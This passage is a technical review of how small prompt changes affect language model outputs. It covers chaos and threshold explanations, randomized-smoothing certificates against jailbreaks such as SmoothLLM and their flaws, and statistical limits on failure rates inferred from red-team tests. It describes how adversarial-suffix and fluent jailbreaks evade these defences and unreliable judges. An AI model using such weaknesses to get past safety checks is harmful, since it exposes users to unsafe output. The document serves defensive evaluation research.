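Physicists have studied order and chaos in discrete, finite systems for decades. In one method, damage spreading, an experimenter runs two copies of a network of on-off switches, flips one switch in one copy, and counts how many switches differ after each step to see whether a small difference grows or shrinks on average. Rollier and Baetens trace the use of this method for locating the boundary between order and chaos back to Derrida and Pomeau (1986).

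Suppose each switch reads K others and follows a random rule, and a share x of the switches differ between the copies. If we treat the inputs as independent, all K agree with probability (1 − x)^K, and then the switch's next value agrees too. Otherwise, the random rule gives different values half the time. The share that differ after the next step is therefore

½·(1 − (1 − x)^K)

For small x, this is about (K/2)·x. With K = 1, the damage halves at every step and dies out. With K = 3, small damage grows by about half at every step, then levels off at about 38% of the switches. K = 2 is the boundary, where small damage fades only slowly.

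Rollier and Baetens point out that growth can't have quite the same meaning in such a system as in a continuous one. The number of differing cells can't exceed the size of the grid, so that number's long-run exponential growth rate is zero under every rule. Only a count of the routes by which one cell influences others can grow exponentially forever.

For example, suppose each cell in a row turns on if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on. Flipping one cell changes three cells after one step. After two steps, nine routes lead from the flipped cell to five cells, which are reached by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes respectively. Two changes to the same cell cancel, so the rows with and without the flip differ only in the three cells reached by an odd number of routes. The number of routes triples at every step, which gives an exponent of ln 3, or about 1.10, even though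 the rows differ in three cells after both the first and second steps. A positive exponent is therefore weaker evidence of diverging behaviour in a discrete system than in a continuous one.

Damage spreading suits language models because it starts from a whole changed token. The results so far are mixed. One changed token can leave most later positions different, although that count misses phrases the texts still share. In the paraphrasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, small edits barely disturbed the cycle, and the damage mostly disappeared. That experiment resembles a switching network more closely than ordinary generation does, because every part of the text can change again in the next round.

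### Finite-size Lyapunov exponents

The other tool measures growth at a chosen size of difference. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large* (1997), introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent to study turbulence. Let τ(δ) be the average time that a difference of size δ takes to grow to r times that size, for instance with r = 2. The exponent is then

λ(δ) = ln r / τ(δ)

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent measures how fast an error of size δ grows. For very small δ, it equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. Aurell and colleagues found that in turbulence, over a range of larger errors, it is inversely proportional to δ², so each doubling of the error takes four times as long as the one before. Large eddies amplify errors more slowly than small ones, so using the ordinary exponent alone could badly underestimate how long a forecast remains useful.

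The same measurement on generated text would give different results under the two main explanations. If the system is chaotic, the finite-size exponent λ(δ) settles at a positive value as δ shrinks. For the other explanation, suppose that a difference stays the same size until it flips a token, with probability kδ per token, and then jumps. The average wait is 1/(kδ) tokens, so λ(δ) = kδ·ln r, which falls to zero in proportion to δ.

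### A test that separates exponential growth from thresholds

The first-divergence time offers a simpler way to make this comparison. The derivation that follows is original and doesn't come from the studies cited.

Suppose a perturbation of size ε changes the logits by a proportional amount, which then grows or shrinks at a rate λ per token. The chance that two runs split at token t, if they have agreed until then, is

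h(t) = k·ε·exp(λt)

Here k combines the network's amplification with how often near-ties occur. Adding up these chances gives the time by which half of all pairs have split:

t½ = (1/λ)·ln(1 + λ·ln 2/(k·ε))

If λ is positive and ε is small enough, the split comes after (1/λ)·ln(1/ε) tokens, plus a constant. Making the perturbation ten times smaller delays the split by ln(10)/λ tokens, however small it already was. This is the usual logarithmic law for chaotic systems, which *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* uses to estimate how long predictions last.

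As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes ln 2/(kε). This is the case of fixed amplification and a token threshold, where a perturbation ten times smaller takes ten times longer to split a pair. If λ is negative, the perturbation fades, and only a share 1 − exp(−kε/|λ|) of pairs ever split.

The table uses a near-tie density of 0.1, taken from the rounding experiments, so k·ε is 0.05 times the initial change in the logit margin. The values of λ are illustrative.

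| Initial change in margin | Median split, λ = 0 | Median split, λ = 0.05 | Pairs that ever split, λ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 220 tokens | 50 tokens | 6% |
| 0.0063 | 2,200 tokens | 94 tokens | 0.6% |
| 0.00063 | 22,000 tokens | 140 tokens | 0.06% |

Polynomial growth would fall in between. If the difference grew as the square root of the number of tokens, a tenfold smaller perturbation would make the wait about 4.6 times longer.

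The test needs perturbations small enough that k·ε is well below λ. With larger ones, most pairs split before the growth has much effect, so the two explanations predict nearly the same splitting times. The experimenter also has to include pairs that haven't split by the end of the text, because leaving them out would make the waits for small perturbations look too short.

### What existing data show

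The logarithmic law does hold in a system known to be chaotic. Jones ran 192 chaotic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations. The two runs separated in 190 of the loops, typically after 0.91 times as many steps as the law predicts. In 182 of 192 periodic loops, the two runs stayed together for all 1,500 steps.

Data on ordinary generation favour the threshold explanation. Cooper and colleagues predicted how often rounding would change a text, with no extra allowance for differences growing from token to token. Their predictions were typically slightly too high, but such growth would have made them too low. With λ = 0.05, a difference grows more than three-million-fold over 300 tokens. Even a margin change of 0.00002, typical of their more precise calculations, would then have split nearly every pair within that length, but the lowest rate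 they observed was 0.08%.

Exponential growth would also make splits more frequent later in a text. Fitting the formula to Khan and R's results gives a λ of about 0.005, a difference from zero that chance alone could explain. In Du and colleagues' test, most splits came early in the text, but the most fragile prompts split first, which could hide a rising chance of splitting in the rest.

An ideal test would perturb only the prompt, once and by a known amount, but in these experiments rounding disturbs the calculation again at every token. Jaca and colleagues did perturb the prompt this way, but only by amounts from 0.00025 to 0.0005. Halving the perturbation would double the wait under the threshold explanation, and would lengthen it by about 14 tokens under chaos with λ = 0.05. Their waits varied so widely that they would have needed many pairs at each size to distinguish the two, and they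 didn't report how the wait depended on size.

They had little room to widen the range of perturbation sizes, because larger perturbations changed the first token and smaller ones ran into the limits of their 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Below that spacing, rounding either erases a perturbation or replaces it with a larger one, so the first-divergence time no longer varies with ε as it should. A curve that flattens near this limit could easily be mistaken for the slow logarithmic increase that chaos produces.

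Higher precision would solve much of this problem. In 32-bit arithmetic the spacing is 8,192 times finer, which leaves room for nearly four tenfold reductions. Repeating the experiment in 64-bit arithmetic would then show whether any flattening comes from rounding or from the model, because only a rounding floor would move with the precision. Low precision can also hide real differences between systems. When Jones repeated his comparison in BF16, chaotic and periodic loops alike separated within one or two steps.

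### How well each explanation fits

Measurement artifacts explain some of the most extreme results. A common way to estimate a Lyapunov exponent is to start a second run at a distance ε from the first, measure how much the distance grows over one step, and then reset it to ε. Jones shows that if each run carries rounding noise of relative size σ, the estimate can't fall below about ln(√2·σ/ε). With σ = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸, this minimum is about 2.65 per step, even in a system with no growth. Making ε ten times smaller would raise the minimum to about 4.95, whereas a true exponent wouldn't change. He traced false positive exponents in early tests of 70-billion-parameter models to a single calculation in lower precision. The same reasoning applies to the huge slopes that Islam and colleagues obtained by dividing by tiny steps. But artifacts can't be the whole explanation, because rewording a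 prompt still changes answers when the arithmetic is exactly reproducible.

In their conclusion, Jaca and colleagues favor near-critical dynamics, often called the edge of chaos. This interpretation fits the near-zero exponents of the looped networks that Tomihari and Karakida trained, and it would explain how a model can stay coherent yet respond to small changes in its input. But fixed amplification would also give an exponent of zero, so the scaling test would have to show polynomial growth to support near-criticality in particular.

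A different kind of critical point involves temperature. Farid describes experiments by Nakaishi and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-2 wrote repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones, with statistics close to those of natural language at the transition. In Farid's own tests, the share of GPT-2 texts that were coherent peaked at 82% at a temperature of 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. These results are evidence of a transition in the statistics of randomly sampled text, but they don't show whether nearby deterministic runs separate exponentially.

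There is strong evidence of chaos in the strict sense under continuous feedback. Jones found it in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and temperature alone produced it in 11 of 14 dense models. This evidence is numerical, however. His rigorous proofs concern periodic orbits, and some runs that looked chaotic settled into a cycle after as many as 97,500 steps. There is also little sign that this chaos carries over to ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication prompts for which its feedback loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished after he adjusted for problem difficulty.

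He also compared answers directly on 256 school mathematics problems, changing only the batch size. Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds back averaged embeddings, changed its answer on 21% of them, and ordinary greedy decoding on 2.3%. When the Soft Thinking software fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers still changed, so most of the instability came from something in the set-up other than the averaging. That set-up solved at most 30% of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary decoding.

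Threshold jumps currently best explain when two greedy runs first separate, including why splits occur at near-ties and why greater precision makes them rarer. They don't explain how far the texts drift apart afterwards, or whether the answers end up different. That later divergence starts from a whole changed token, so damage spreading is a better tool for studying it than an exponent defined for infinitesimal differences. An experiment could replace single tokens at many points in a text and measure how often the later text returns to its original meaning.

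## Certified robustness for text: randomized smoothing

Whether or not prompt sensitivity is chaotic, a safety argument would be stronger with a proof that small edits can't change a model's behaviour. Lipschitz bounds on large language models are too loose to provide one. Randomized smoothing instead builds a new system around the model, and the proof applies to that system.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input and alters each one at random. It runs the model on every copy, reduces each result to a simple outcome such as "refused" or "complied", and takes the majority outcome as the system's answer. Random alterations often turn two similar inputs into the same copies, and the model treats identical copies identically, so a limited edit to the input can change only a limited share of the outcomes. If the majority is large enough, the edit provably cannot change the system's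 answer.

### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best-known guarantee of this kind, for image classifiers. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with weaker guarantees. The software adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gives the same label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

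R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it gives 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The proof uses the classifier most vulnerable to the change among all those that give the label to a share p of the copies. This classifier has a single flat boundary at right angles to the change. Moving the image a distance d lowers this classifier's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier keeps at least as large a share.

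Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and Cohen and his co-authors could certify the correct label for 49% of images against any change of length 0.5. For changes of length 3 they needed σ = 1, which reduced accuracy to 44%, and they could certify the correct label for only 12% of images. A change of length 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

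### Why a jagged function is no obstacle

The theorem holds for any classifier, even one whose labels alternate on an arbitrarily fine scale. Smoothing still works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. A shift of σ/10 changes the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.04. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Newhouse and colleagues could get a small Lipschitz bound only by restricting the network itself.

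Smoothing can provide a certificate even for a chaotic function. Suppose we run the logistic map for 50 steps and ask whether the result is above 0.1. A change of about 10⁻¹⁵ in the starting value can reverse the answer. If we instead take many copies of the starting value 0.3 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each, the copies spread over the whole interval long before step 50, and about 80% of them end above 0.1. The majority answer is "yes", and the formula guarantees that shifting the starting value by less than about 0.008 will not change it.

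However, the majority answer would be "yes" from almost any other starting value too, so it gives no information about this one. Jaggedness doesn't invalidate the proof, but it can make the certificate useless. A certificate is useful only if the model behaves consistently across most altered copies of an input and still responds to differences in meaning. Refusals may meet the first condition fairly often, since the models Heverin tested kept refusing most reworded versions of a refused request.

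### Why words need a different kind of noise

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so adding 0.3 to it means nothing. Researchers can add noise to the embeddings, but the gaps between tokens then limit the certificate just as they limit a Lipschitz radius. They therefore alter the text itself, by replacing characters, hiding or swapping tokens, or rewriting sentences. They usually measure the distance between two texts as the number of characters or tokens that differ.

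### Using an attack's fragility against it

Some jailbreaks work by adding a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. Prompt sensitivity helps the defender here, because small changes to the string can stop it from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that altering 10% of the characters in a string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each. The replacements can fall anywhere in the prompt because the attack's location is unknown. A judge labels the model's response to each copy as harmful or safe, and the system returns one of the responses with the majority label.

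The certificate assumes that the added string is "k-unstable": the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters have changed, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy gets a safe response. A tie counts as safe, so the vote comes out safe with probability

P = Σ C(N,t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N−t)

where the sum runs from t = N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and α = 0.8, at least half are safe with probability 0.994. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so it also makes a bad situation worse. With α = 0.4, the vote comes out safe only 37% of the time with 10 copies and 3% of the time with 100.

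α can be calculated by counting the possible choices of characters to replace. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the software replaces 24 characters at random in each copy. On average, 10 of the replacements fall in the added string, and at least 6 do in 97.8% of copies. If k is 6 and every replacement differs from the original character, α is 0.978.

This certifies the chance of a safe response to one attack prompt. It doesn't certify a distance around ordinary prompts, because the only distance involved, k, is part of the assumption. Nobody can check that assumption for an attack they haven't seen.

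It also fails for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still worked after k characters had changed. The success rate fell exponentially and levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, it was roughly

0.292·exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. They replaced the strict assumption with a looser one, that the attack works with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. An ε of 0.05 requires k = 6 here, and α is then at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929.

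Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest 10 copies to reach a 95% chance of a safe outcome. The number of copies is not the weak point, because two are enough under their formula. A tie counts as safe, and the chance that both copies fail is 0.5%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated ε from an average over many attack prompts, but the formula needs a value for each prompt. Suppose 5% of attack prompts still work after every alteration and the rest always fail. The average success rate is 5%, and with α = 0.95 and 10 copies the formula gives a 99.9997% probability of a safe outcome. The true probability is 95%, however many copies are used. This concern is realistic because Larsen and Heverin both found failures concentrated in a minority of requests. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

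Randomly altering characters also makes harmless prompts harder for the model to read. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an instruction-following test in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. SmoothLLM reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 63.2% to 44.0% and roughly halved that of three open models. Their method disrupts each copy and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, so that the model reads ordinary text. With the best way of choosing repairs, accuracy was 61.2%. A response with 10 copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model.

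Their guarantee is that the vote ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but by the binomial formula, 0.70 is enough. The guarantee does not certify a distance and, like SmoothLLM's, depends on α, which is unknown for a new attack.

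They then try to show that enough disruption will raise α to the required level. This step uses what they call a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas the argument requires α to rise at some minimum rate. This gap matters in the experiments, where the defended GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied 31% of the time against an attack that writes fluent prompts. Fluent prompts don't depend on an exact string of characters, so disruption is less likely to make them fail.

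### Certifying a number of changed words

A certificate that assumes nothing about the attack has to use the overlap between altered copies, as the one for images does. Suppose the software hides each token independently with probability β, and an attacker has replaced d tokens. All d are hidden with probability β^d, and the copy is then identical to one made from the original prompt. If an outcome had a share p of the votes before the edit, its new share p′ satisfies

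p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

Even if p is 1, a majority is certain to survive only when β^d is above one half. The software therefore has to hide more than half of the prompt to tolerate one replaced token, and about nine tenths to tolerate six, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. A tiny change to an image barely reduces the overlap, but a replaced token shows in a share 1 − β of the copies, however close its meaning is to the original.

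*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dropping the majority vote. It certifies the output of a harm detector, a language model that labels a request safe or unsafe, rather than the reply to the request. The smoothed detector flags a request if more than 0.0046% of its altered copies are labelled unsafe. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.9999, at least 0.09% of copies are still labelled unsafe after three tokens are replaced, which is well above the threshold.

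On 50 harmful requests, the smoothed GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. The smoothing replaced random tokens instead of hiding them, but the two methods give similar radii. In a second set-up, the researchers padded the end of the prompt and let the attacker change only tokens after the first ten. A Llama 3 detector with 8 billion parameters then had an average radius of 6.41 tokens.

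These radii count only replacements, whereas edit distance usually also includes insertions and deletions. Such a certificate would not cover even an extra space.

The low threshold is essential. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 10% in the six configurations they checked, the average radius fell to zero. They chose 0.0046% because the detector flagged none of the 100,000 altered copies of each harmless prompt they used. They didn't test the threshold on new prompts, so the false alarm rate in real use is unknown.

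It also means the method needs a lot of computation. Each certificate took a million altered copies, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight GPUs. In ordinary use, the system would have to examine tens of thousands of copies of every incoming prompt, because an attack could push the share of flagged copies down to the threshold of about one in 22,000.

The radii are small partly because changing a few words can change what a request means. If replacing two words turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a good detector should change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens they would have to strip of meaning before each request stopped being harmful, and concluded that the average radius should not exceed 2.12 tokens. The certificates come close to this limit for short requests. For requests repeated five times in a row, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens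 but the best certificate reached only 6.84, so better proofs could certify larger radii for longer prompts.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. Their method, stratified ablation, always shows the model the developer's full template but only a random sample of k of the user's N tokens. They also train the model to handle the missing tokens. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack, while accuracy on harmless prompts falls only from 96.5% to 94.1%.

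The radii don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a sample contains none of the replaced tokens. The theorem requires the winning outcome to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives a required lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). With 70% of the tokens visible and one replaced, ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1. The replaced token appears in 70% of the samples, so if it always determined the model's output, the original winning outcome would lose the vote.

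The table compares the reported median radii with the largest that the proof allows. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Even as published, the theorem can't give an average radius of 14.6 tokens. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each prompt, and if every copy agreed, the remaining statistical uncertainty would still limit the radius to seven tokens. Their measured results don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of tokens visible, the success rate of one attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence of a useful defence but not a guarantee.

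### Paraphrases, judges and the bare model

A radius of two tokens covers few of the ways people reword a request. For example, "How do I reset my password?" and "What should I do if I can't log in?" differ at almost every position.

Smoothing with paraphrases has not solved this. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that preserve the meaning instead of random character changes, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than other defences. But to certify such a method, researchers would have to know how often two paraphrases of a request lead to the same rewritten copies. That overlap is β^d when the method hides tokens, but nobody has a comparable formula that holds for every possible paraphrase when a language model rewrites the sentences.

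The guarantees for responses also rely on the judge. Robey and colleagues assume a function that correctly classifies responses as harmful or safe, but Zhang found that a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. If an attack works on 70% of copies and the judge misses 40% of the harmful responses, the judge labels 58% of responses safe. With 10 copies, the vote is then "safe" about 80% of the time, and nearly half of the responses that the system returns after a "safe" vote are harmful. A perfect judge would make much of the voting unnecessary, because the system could check a single ordinary response and withhold it if it was harmful.

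A certificate for the smoothed system guarantees almost nothing about the bare model. If the software hides each of 20 tokens with probability 0.1, only about 12% of the copies are identical to the original prompt. The model could give a harmful answer to that exact prompt every time, and the smoothed system would still return a safe answer if the model answered the other 88% of the copies safely. Users therefore get the protection only if the developer deploys the smoothed system, with all its extra queries. Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one prompt, so a claim about all the prompts users might send still requires a statistical argument.

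## What a safety claim based on sampled prompts assumes

Inferring an upper limit on a model's overall failure rate from a sample of prompts requires several assumptions, but the model doesn't have to respond smoothly to small changes in the prompt.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts that users send, and testers draw n of these prompts at random, independently of one another. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability

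(1 − p)^n

A high failure rate would make a clean result unlikely. Testers can therefore rule out every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 tests with no failures, which is 3,000 failures in a million requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to two common sizes of safety test. If no prompt produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

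The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no failures. The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with some failures. One failure in 1,000 prompts raises the limit to 0.47%, and three raise it to 0.77%.

### Why a jagged model does not invalidate the bound

The derivation assumes only that the draws are independent and that the failure rate p is fixed, so it holds whether or not similar prompts get similar answers.

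An extreme example of jagged behavior is a program that scrambles each prompt into a number, so that changing one letter gives an unrelated number, and fails whenever the number falls in the lowest 0.3% of the range. The chance that 1,000 random prompts would all pass is still about 5%, the same as for a smooth model that fails on 0.3% of prompts.

The requirement that p stay fixed is demanding. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists four things that must not change between certification and deployment: the model's weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts. The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses 40% of failures, a limit of 0.3% on detected failures allows a true rate of up to 0.5%.

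Developers can also invalidate the bound by choosing a model after seeing its results. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, on separate samples of 1,000 prompts. The chance that at least one version has no failures in its test is about 64%. If they release that version and report only its test, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. The same problem arises if they train the model on the prompts it failed and then retest it on them.

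### What sensitivity does break

Sensitivity weakens the inference that prompts similar to a tested one are also safe. If a model responded smoothly enough to changes in the prompt, each passed test would show that a small region of similar prompts also passes. For the scrambling program, passing a test doesn't change the odds for the same prompt with an extra space, which still has a 0.3% chance of failing.

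Real models fall between these extremes. A model that refuses a request will probably refuse a reworded version too, but Heverin's tests found successful rewordings for about 30% of refused requests. "The model refuses this request" is therefore a claim about a set of wordings, and testers have to sample from that set to support it. A developer who corrects the response to one reported prompt has not shown that the correction works for other wordings.

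Above temperature zero, a single run is also weak evidence about a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats each prompt as having some probability of producing a harmful reply, and bounds that probability by applying the Clopper-Pearson method to repeated replies. After one clean reply, the upper limit is 95%. It falls to 26% after 10 clean replies and 3% after 100. The lower limit stays at zero throughout, so a tester can't tell from clean replies whether a prompt never causes harm or rarely does.

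However, one run per prompt is enough for a claim about the average failure rate. Each run samples a prompt and a reply to it, so p is the failure rate across both prompts and replies. A prompt that fails half the time contributes half as much to p as one that always fails.

### Groups of related prompts

Testers often enlarge a small set of prompts by rewording each one. Suppose they write 10 versions of each of 100 base prompts, for a total of 1,000 tests. Results for versions of the same prompt are likely to be correlated, so the 1,000 tests provide less information than 1,000 independently sampled prompts would.

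Let m be the number of tests in a group, σ² the variance of one result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same group. The variance of the group's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

For independent tests it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten versions per prompt, this is 1 + 9ρ. The effective number of tests is 1,000 divided by this value. For each correlation, the table also gives one pattern of behaviour that would produce it at an overall failure rate of 1%.

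| Correlation ρ | Effective tests | Approximate limit after no failures | Pattern with a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 1% of base prompts fail in every wording |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% | 2% of base prompts fail in half their wordings |
| 0.09 | 552 | 0.5% | 10% of base prompts fail in a tenth of their wordings |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | Every base prompt fails in 1% of its wordings |

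Prompt sensitivity therefore makes individual answers harder to predict but can make rewordings more informative about the average. If the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the other nine versions only repeat the first result, whereas if its response varies unpredictably with the wording, each version is almost a new test. Even so, 1,000 unrelated base prompts would count as 1,000 tests at any value of ρ, so rewording prompts takes less effort than writing new ones but isn't more informative.

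Heverin's results for GPT-4o suggest an intermediate value of ρ for refusals. A statistical model that gives each request its own failure rate fits the results when ρ is about 0.24. At that value, the 1,000 tests would provide about as much information as 316 independent tests.

These limits are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the rule of three depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur calls the substitution a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each group's failure rate from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, that model gives a limit of 1.0%, compared with 1.6% from the substitution. If the failing prompts all fail in half their wordings, the limit is 1.5%, although ρ is almost the same. For rare failures, the substitution gives a higher limit than necessary, provided that ρ is right.

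ρ is harder to determine, and a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it because every result is the same. The safe choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count only the base prompts. This is valid if the base prompts are independent draws, since one wording from each group would already make 100 independent tests.

Correlations in real tests vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured them on school mathematics problems generated from templates, which keep a problem's structure and change details such as names and numbers. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points across draws of ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation, ρ, was about 0.74, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. When Qiu estimated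 ρ from separate questions and widened the intervals accordingly, they contained it 93% of the time.

Results on programming tasks from the same code repository had a typical correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The correlation also differed between AI systems on the same tasks, so a value measured on one system may not apply to another.

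Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, Anthropic, 2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

### What counts as one test

Testers have to decide what to count, such as prompts or responses, before they can apply any of these formulas. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that evaluators rated more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses (0.24% to 1.2%) could have been rated this way. The published figures don't include the exact number. The rate per response matters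 more to users because responses are what they receive.

For agents, the natural unit to count is a whole run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on what came before, so the steps are not independent. Suppose an agent completes 50 runs of 200 steps without a failure. Treating the 10,000 steps as independent would give a limit of 0.03% per step, but the evidence supports the limit obtained by counting runs, which is 5.8% per run.

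The same applies to human attackers. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second independent trial would require a different expert to start again, with no information shared between the two.

### Weather and climate

Averages can be stable even when individual outcomes are unpredictable, as with climate and weather. Because weather is chaotic, forecasters cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

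The logistic map behaves the same way. Its value after 50 steps is unpredictable in practice, but for almost every starting point, about 80% of its values over a long run are above 0.1.

Testers estimate a language model's failure rate by averaging over independently drawn prompts. Because the draws are independent, the average stabilizes as testers add prompts, whether or not the model is chaotic. A climate average requires more, because it follows one system through time and is reliable only if the effect of the system's starting state eventually fades.

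Stable averages can fail in several ways:

- **The conditions change.** With a constant of 4, about 20% of the logistic map's results are above 0.9. With 3.3, none are once the map has settled into its cycle. A model's failure rate can shift in a similar way when its users or its system prompt change.
- **The average depends on the starting point.** Jones's feedback loop can get stuck on either of two phrases, so observing one run for a long time reveals nothing about the other phrase. An agent that keeps rereading its own notes could have the same problem.
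- **Something shared moves every result.** If testers put 1,000 questions into one template, they have tested 1,000 questions but only one template.

### Sampling the templates as well

Testers can deal with the shared template by sampling templates too, but running every question in every template is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the cost with a method called PromptEval. It runs a small, balanced selection of template and question pairs and fits the model

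ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ(i) − β(j)

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ(i) measures how favourable template i is, and β(j) measures how difficult question j is. The fitted model estimates the results for template-question pairs that weren't tested. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, this gave accurate estimates of how scores varied across 100 templates, using about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations.

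They also ran 15 open models on the full set of 100 templates. Averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects, accuracy depended little on the template, but within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 percentage points.

Independent flips could explain much of this difference. Suppose 27% of questions are unstable, as in the check by Hua and colleagues, and the model gets each of them right half the time. The expected gap across 100 templates is then about 8 points for a subject with 250 questions and about 1 point for all 14,000 questions.

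For a safety claim, the low end of the distribution is more useful than the average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5th percentile as a guide to what users unfamiliar with prompting can expect, although extreme percentiles take more data to estimate than the median. The simple form of their model assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount in log-odds, so if one template causes a failure on one particular question, the fitted model will mostly smooth it away.

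### Error bars for evaluations

Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population. The variance of the average score is then

(V + W/K)/n

where n is the number of questions, V is the variance between questions in the model's expected score, W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third. Even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because only new questions reduce the part that comes from V.

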